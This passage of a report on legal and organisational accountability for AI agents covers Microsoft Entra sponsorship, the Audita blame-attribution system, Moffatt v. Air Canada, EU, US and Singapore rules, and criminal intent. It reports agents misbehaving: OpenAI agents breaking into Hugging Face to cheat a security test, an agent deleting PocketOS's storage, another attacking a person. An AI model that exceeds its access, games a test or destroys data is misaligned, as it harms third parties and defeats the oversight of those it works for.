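| Sponsor | Yes, at least one for each agent | Decide whether the company still needs the agent, request access for it, disable it or delete it in a way that others can reverse |
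| Owner | No | Change the agent's settings and credentials, restore it or delete it permanently |
| Manager | No | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

Microsoft uses "owner" for an agent's technical administrator. The sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and can stop it, is closer to an outcome owner. But a sponsor who isn't also an owner can't change the agent's settings, so they may depend on someone else to correct a recurring mistake.

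If nobody names a sponsor when a person creates an agent through an application, that person usually becomes the sponsor. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. A register could therefore list dozens of people for one agent, each assuming that someone else is looking after it.

Microsoft's documentation is not quite consistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft says in its overview that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, but elsewhere it lists this transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff, alongside emails to the manager and any other sponsors. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* seems to reconcile the two by warning that, without such workflows, sponsorship transfers without notification.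 The consultancy Simform concludes from the documentation that sponsorship transfers only if a company has set up the workflow and recorded the sponsor's manager. A company could check by removing a test account that sponsors agents and seeing what happens to them.

If an agent is transferred to a new sponsor without notice, the register stays complete, but the new sponsor may not know the agent exists. This might have happened to the manager at the booking company with the help-page agent. Or the writer might have stayed on the register as its sponsor, having only moved to another department. The workflows can cover staff who change jobs as well as those who leave, if an administrator sets them up to do so.

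Expiring access is a better safeguard. In Entra, a company can give an agent access to a system until a certain date. The sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. If the help-page agent's permission to publish had expired at the end of June, it couldn't have restored the wrong refund period in the summer.

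Agents in other Microsoft products can lose their owner. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" if its owner has left or changed roles, because nobody then manages its settings. An administrator can give such agents new owners, or transfer many of them to managers at once. According to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*, these bulk transfers happen only when an administrator starts them. The documentation describes what the software is meant to do, but doesn't show whether companies use these features or whether new owners pay attention. A register also can't identify the owner of an agent that nobody registered.

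### When several agents contributed

Even with complete records, people may disagree about which of several agents caused a problem. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tries to calculate the answer. Du and Chen designed it for software agents and for robots that take commands from AI, but it would also work in an office.

Suppose Audita is applied to a case in which a hotel loses a large group booking. Two of the booking company's agents each sent a cancellation, and either one would have been enough to cancel the booking. A third agent had a duty to block cancellations of that size but did nothing. A fourth sent a cancellation that never arrived.

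1. Every agent signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in batches, so anyone can detect later changes.
2. The company defines the bad outcome as a test that software can apply to the record, such as "the group booking no longer exists".
3. The system works backwards through the listed messages to find those that could have led to the outcome.
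4. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which clears the fourth agent.
5. It grades the remaining agents, including any that failed to do something they had a duty to do.
6. It reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the outcome becomes less likely.
7. It compares what each agent did with the duties that the company had registered for it.

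The grade in step 5 is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a smallest set of actions or omissions, including one by the agent, that would have prevented the outcome if they had gone differently. W is whatever else has to stay as it was for that to hold, and the bars mean the number of items in each set. If several such sets exist, the agent gets the highest grade that any of them gives. Changing one cancellation would not have saved the booking, because the other would still have gone through. X therefore contains both cancellations, W is empty, and the two agents each get ½. The third agent could have saved the booking alone, so it gets 1.

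These grades add up to 2 because they aren't shares of a fixed total. Audita therefore doesn't rely on the assumption that made Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem doubtful. It also reports causing harm separately from breaking a rule, so an agent that contributed to the outcome but fulfilled all its duties counts as involved, not culpable.

Du and Chen make three assumptions:

- The company can rerun its agents exactly. With models that it reaches over the internet and can't fix in place, the rerun gives only statistical support.
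- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Cursor's first agents, which coordinated through a shared file, would have broken this condition unless the system also recorded every change to the file.
- Nobody steals a signing key, so the signature shows who acted. Lending a key would cause the same problem, as Manji's account did at Bashi AI.

Du and Chen tested several methods on a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. For each method, they added up the differences between its grades and the correct ones. This error averaged 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the right answers to the problems. It averaged 0.223 for the best competing method, which comes from game theory, and 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. On the smallest model they tried, the game-theory method did better than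 Audita.

Audita made no errors in the main tests on simulated robot accidents. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, while the language-model judges always named somebody, though the prompt allowed "none" as an answer. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, they could frame an innocent party every time, but forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

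These results somewhat overstate how well Audita works. The correct answers rest on the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, and a judge that names one culprit can't match an answer that has two. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges. A company with ordinary logs would therefore gain little from it. Du and Chen haven't yet tried the system on physical robots or in a working business. The calculation time also roughly doubles with each additional suspect.

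Audita's verdicts also depend heavily on which duties the company registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed those duties but not the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If nobody had a registered duty to check the refund period on the help page, Audita would have found nobody in breach of one. If the culpable party is an agent, someone still has to look up which person answers for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning that responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive culprit afterwards.

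### Anonymity and privacy

Identification works best when operators are willing to be identified. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, with no deployer to attach an identifier or keep logs. They suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for large deployments. But a single agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator stayed anonymous, would probably be too small to notice.

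Websites could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. But NIST warns that a business may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. Refusing unidentified agents could therefore encourage people to disguise them, much as bans on AI-written code encourage contributors to hide their use of AI.

Tracing an agent's actions to a person can also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent does someone's shopping, writes their letters and books their medical appointments, a log of its actions is close to a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance. They propose giving investigators only the detail an investigation needs, starting with totals or records without names. To identify a user, an investigator would have to show a compelling need, get approval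 from an independent third party, or both.

An agent's action can be traced to a person without publishing that person's name. South and colleagues describe credentials that let a person or an agent reveal only the facts a particular website needs. The hotel's manager doesn't need to know who set up the rate agent. The travel website could keep that name private and pass the complaint to the booking company, as long as somebody there answers on a Saturday night.

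## Whom does the law hold answerable?

Suppose the hotel traces the $19 rate to the booking company and learns who set up the agent. It still has to find out whether anyone must pay for the loss on those rooms. It can't claim from the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't own money, make a contract in its own name or answer a lawsuit. Any claim has to be against a human or a company.

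### An "agent" that is not an agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and owes that person loyalty. An AI system can't agree to anything or owe anybody loyalty. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article in which Adrian McCullagh therefore treats "AI agent" as a technical label with no legal meaning. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, takes a similar view. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she calls such a system "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", however independently it works.

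Treating an AI agent as a tool stops a company from blaming the agent, but it can also make a victim's case harder. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was careful. But when a tool causes harm, the victim normally has to show that some person was careless or that the tool was defective.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper think calling AI systems "mere tools" is too simple. They still reject legal personality for AI and argue that liability must end with a person or an organisation, as Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reports.

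### Blaming the chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame an AI system failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on another page of the website, ruled out applications after travel.

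Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

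Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless in giving it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it had caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points. He saw no reason for a customer to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

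The customer who lost a refund because of the booking company's help page might have a similar claim, but could have trouble proving reliance. A customer who read about the 30 days before subscribing could say that the page influenced the decision. One who first saw the page when asking for the money back would need another argument, such as that the page formed part of the contract.

The law firm Jones Walker points out that *Moffatt* doesn't bind American courts and was a straightforward consumer dispute. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it never showed the tribunal.

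California adopted a similar principle in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is the argument Matthias's case for a responsibility gap depends on. In a case like PocketOS, each of the three companies could also try to shift part of the loss to the other two.

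### What the FTC's chairman said

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also rejects the idea that an agent can take the blame. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson used a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 to criticise language that makes agents sound like people, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?"

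The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that Ferguson also suggested developers should be liable if agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone. Days later, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, the first US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

In 2024 Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, for the fake reviews its customers could produce with it. The two positions are compatible if the liable party is whoever puts the tool to work, which was the customer in Rytr's case and the developer in the security tests. But his remark about tools concerns a tool that does what someone told it to, and is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for.

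Ferguson also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied, though the FTC has not made that a formal rule.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

*Moffatt* and the California statute deal with harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act also sets duties in advance, and two of its articles directly concern oversight.

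Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who build a system or sell it under their name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

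Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

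These duties are close to the conditions for real ownership described earlier. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but an overseer with four seconds for each decision could hardly have the necessary support.

The duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems used for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan or deciding who gets public benefits. The second is systems that are certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or safety components of them. A general-purpose agent isn't on the list by itself, but a company that uses one for a listed purpose can take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

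A 2026 amendment postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Authorities will then be able to fine companies that break the rules, but the fines won't compensate anyone who was harmed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate victims, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for instance because of an update or because the system kept learning. This partly addresses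 Matthias's example of a lift that changed its own behaviour after leaving the factory.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but only for individuals. It doesn't cover someone who has only lost money.

| What the agent did | Do the AI Act's high-risk duties cover it? | Could the victim claim under the Product Liability Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Published a wrong refund period | No | No, the customer only lost money |
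| Refused someone a loan | Yes, from December 2027 | No, for the same reason |
| Deleted a company's database | Not usually | No, companies can't claim |
| Deleted a family's photographs | Not usually | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a deployer's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses money because a company neglected its agent must therefore rely on national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

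### Singapore's division of tasks

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary but more specific about agents than the AI Act. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, and to divide responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. It also covers how responsibility is divided between a company and its outside suppliers, which contracts can settle. It recommends that a person approve certain steps, especially those that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment, and that companies check whether this approval works in practice.

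Under this advice, PocketOS's agent would have had to ask before deleting the storage volume. The framework can't determine who pays if the company never set up that check. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has also examined the private-law side, but according to Jones Walker, its paper doesn't prescribe a single way to divide responsibility.

### How far existing law goes

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks existing law can deal with many of agents' mistakes. In *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), he writes that the harder questions begin when delegation becomes loss of control. Herbosch (2025) likewise argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume.

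*Moffatt* supports them, because Rivers needed no new law or theory of machine agency to decide it. It is also fairly obvious whom to sue over a wrong refund period, a mispriced room or an unwanted email. Existing law works less well when nobody can find the operator, when nobody could have foreseen the harm, when a crime requires intent, or when each victim loses too little to sue.

### When nobody can find the operator

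To sue, a victim has to name a defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the summary of a law article that tests five legal doctrines on three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and runs the agent; in the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known; in the third, nobody can identify either. All five doctrines fail at some point in the third kind because nobody can be found to bear responsibility.

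Shambaugh was in a similar position when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, except that the models' makers were known. A court can sometimes order a platform to reveal who is behind an anonymous account, but someone has to pay to seek the order, and the platform may know only a throwaway email address.

A US Senate bill, S. 5051, could make agents easier to trace. It would have the standards institute NIST find or develop ways for outsiders to verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle who is liable when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority.

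If the law made the agent itself a legal person, the victim could sue it but might not recover any money, because an agent with no funds or insurance can't pay damages.

### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

Negligence law generally makes people pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact event, which is close to Thompson's view of blame. *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026) discusses MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told people employers could fire workers for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall programmed that answer, but Fung compares such a system to a credit card approval model, whose makers can measure its chance of error in advance. A deployer that has measured the error rate, or easily could have, will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an error.

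Long runs make it harder to establish who is answerable. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a model that drafts an email. The user reads the draft and decides whether to send it, so it is clear who did what. An agent that runs on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages itself produces a long and partly hidden chain of causes. The further the result is from the instruction, the more easily the operator can argue that it was unforeseeable.

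Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking reasonable care. Lawmakers in Washington are considering several versions of developer liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers strictly liable for harm. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. When Hawley announced his plans, he also wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

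Another bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, focuses on developers. Under it, a deployer can be liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The booking company stopped paying attention but did neither of these things, so a customer would have to rely on other law to hold it liable.

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to every harm that AI causes. Agents range from harmless to dangerous, which is one good reason for caution. The developer of a general model also can't know whether a customer will leave an agent unattended. If the developer always pays, the customer has less reason to assign the agent an owner. Strict liability for deployers would avoid that problem, but a small firm might be unable to pay for a large loss.

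### When a crime requires intent

An operator who orders an AI agent to commit fraud is in much the same position as someone who commits it with any other tool. Criminal law also treats a person who commits a crime through an unwitting helper, known as an innocent agent, as if they had committed it themselves. A guilty person is harder to find when the operator gave a lawful instruction and the AI agent broke the law to carry it out.

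This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a security test. Chris Painter of METR told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the law as it stands for such cases. The law professor Paul Ohm told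 senators that reports of the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, sees a possible way to prove knowledge. The first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but after several incidents no company can. This argument is persuasive about the general risk, but it doesn't show that anyone knew a particular agent was going to enter a particular system.

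*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts have never been able to observe intent directly. They infer it from conduct, and sometimes attribute it to people or companies for practical reasons. Courts could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to identifiable people. This seems easier to accept when the result is a payment than when it is a prison sentence, because punishing someone for an intention they didn't have is a serious injustice.

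Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that hires people through a gig-work platform. Each worker might do one harmless-looking task, such as delivering a parcel, without knowing that it is part of a crime. If the user gave a lawful goal and none of the workers knew about the plan, perhaps nobody has the intent the crime requires. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, and separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The second proposal is easier to defend, because the first would be hard on a courier who had no practical way to find out who or what had ordered the delivery.

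The gap in criminal law doesn't necessarily prevent a civil claim. Ohm thinks negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply to the Hugging Face incident. But Hugging Face decided not to sue, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Instead, an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

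### When the loss is too small to sue over

Moffatt had no lawyer and waited 15 months from booking the flights to get a decision worth C$812. Many people would have given up, and a company can save money if they do. Suppose a wrong help page costs 500 customers $40 each in a year, and an owner who costs the company $5,000 a year would have prevented it. Leaving aside legal fees and reputation,

company's payout = customers harmed × loss each × share who claim and win

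If every customer claims, the company pays $20,000, so paying for an owner saves it money. If ten claim, it pays $400 and has no financial reason to pay for an owner. The customers together lose four times what the owner costs, but the owner is worth the cost to the company only if at least a quarter of them claim successfully.

Customers can sometimes sue as a group, unless their contracts prevent it. A regulator can also act for all of them. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as the substantial injury the agency must show in an unfairness case. But the FTC can pursue only a fraction of the complaints it receives, and a wrong refund period on one company's website is unlikely to be a priority.

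Other victims never learn that they have a claim. Newsroom America reports that California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to disclose only the gravest incidents, such as those with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A false police tip falls far below that threshold. After Anthropic disclosed the tip in October, a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but Stanciuc mentions no penalty for those that don't.

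### The law of dogs and wolves

Animals also act in ways that their owners didn't choose, and courts have long had rules for the harm they do. Under the traditional common law, someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a wolf, is strictly liable if it injures anyone. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this animal was dangerous. Lawyers sometimes call this the one-bite rule, because a dog's first bite gives its owner reason to know that it is dangerous. Many American states have since made owners liable for the first bite too.

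Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, proposes treating AI agents in a similar way. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he classifies them by how domesticated or dangerous they are, from Pomeranian through pit bull and fox to wolf. An agent that sorts a user's photographs might be a Pomeranian, while one built to find weaknesses in computer systems would be closer to a wolf.

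This avoids choosing one rule for every agent, and an owner doesn't need to have intended the harm. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks follows the same logic as the one-bite rule. But it is hard to decide which kind of animal an agent resembles. A dog's species is fixed, whereas PocketOS's agent became dangerous only when it found a powerful key, so a court would have to classify the whole set-up rather than the model. Builders can also update a model, and it isn't obvious whether an agent's record of good behaviour should still count afterwards.

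The comparison with dogs is also of little use when an agent, like a stray, has no known owner. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues address this problem in *Charter of the AI Forest*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), the paper covers agents whose principal is hidden or doesn't exist, and draws on how the law dealt with earlier non-human actors. The subtitle refers to "legal bodies" for autonomous agents. Such a body could give victims something to sue, but someone would have to fund or insure it before the harm occurred.

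### When the work is merely poor

Liability generally begins with a loss that a court can recognise, and much of the trouble with agents' work doesn't produce one. A stranger whose worthless pull request takes up an hour of a maintainer's time usually owes the project no legal duty to submit good code. A worker who has to redo a colleague's AI-generated report can complain to a manager but is unlikely to have a legal claim. Code that works today but takes four times as long to change next year isn't necessarily defective in law.

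Contracts can cover some of this. A customer can require software of a certain quality, with repairs for two years, and refuse to pay for less. This protects only people who can negotiate, and most readers of a help page and nearly all volunteers cannot.

Even a successful claim usually ends with a payment from the company. The court doesn't decide which employee should have checked the agent, and an insurer may cover the cost without anyone changing how the work is done. Article 26 of the AI Act goes further by requiring deployers to give particular people the authority to oversee a system before it harms anyone. But it applies only to high-risk systems and is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a dull, repetitive or slightly wrong page doesn't breach it.

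In February 2023, a year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt within 14 days but did not require anyone to correct the chatbot.
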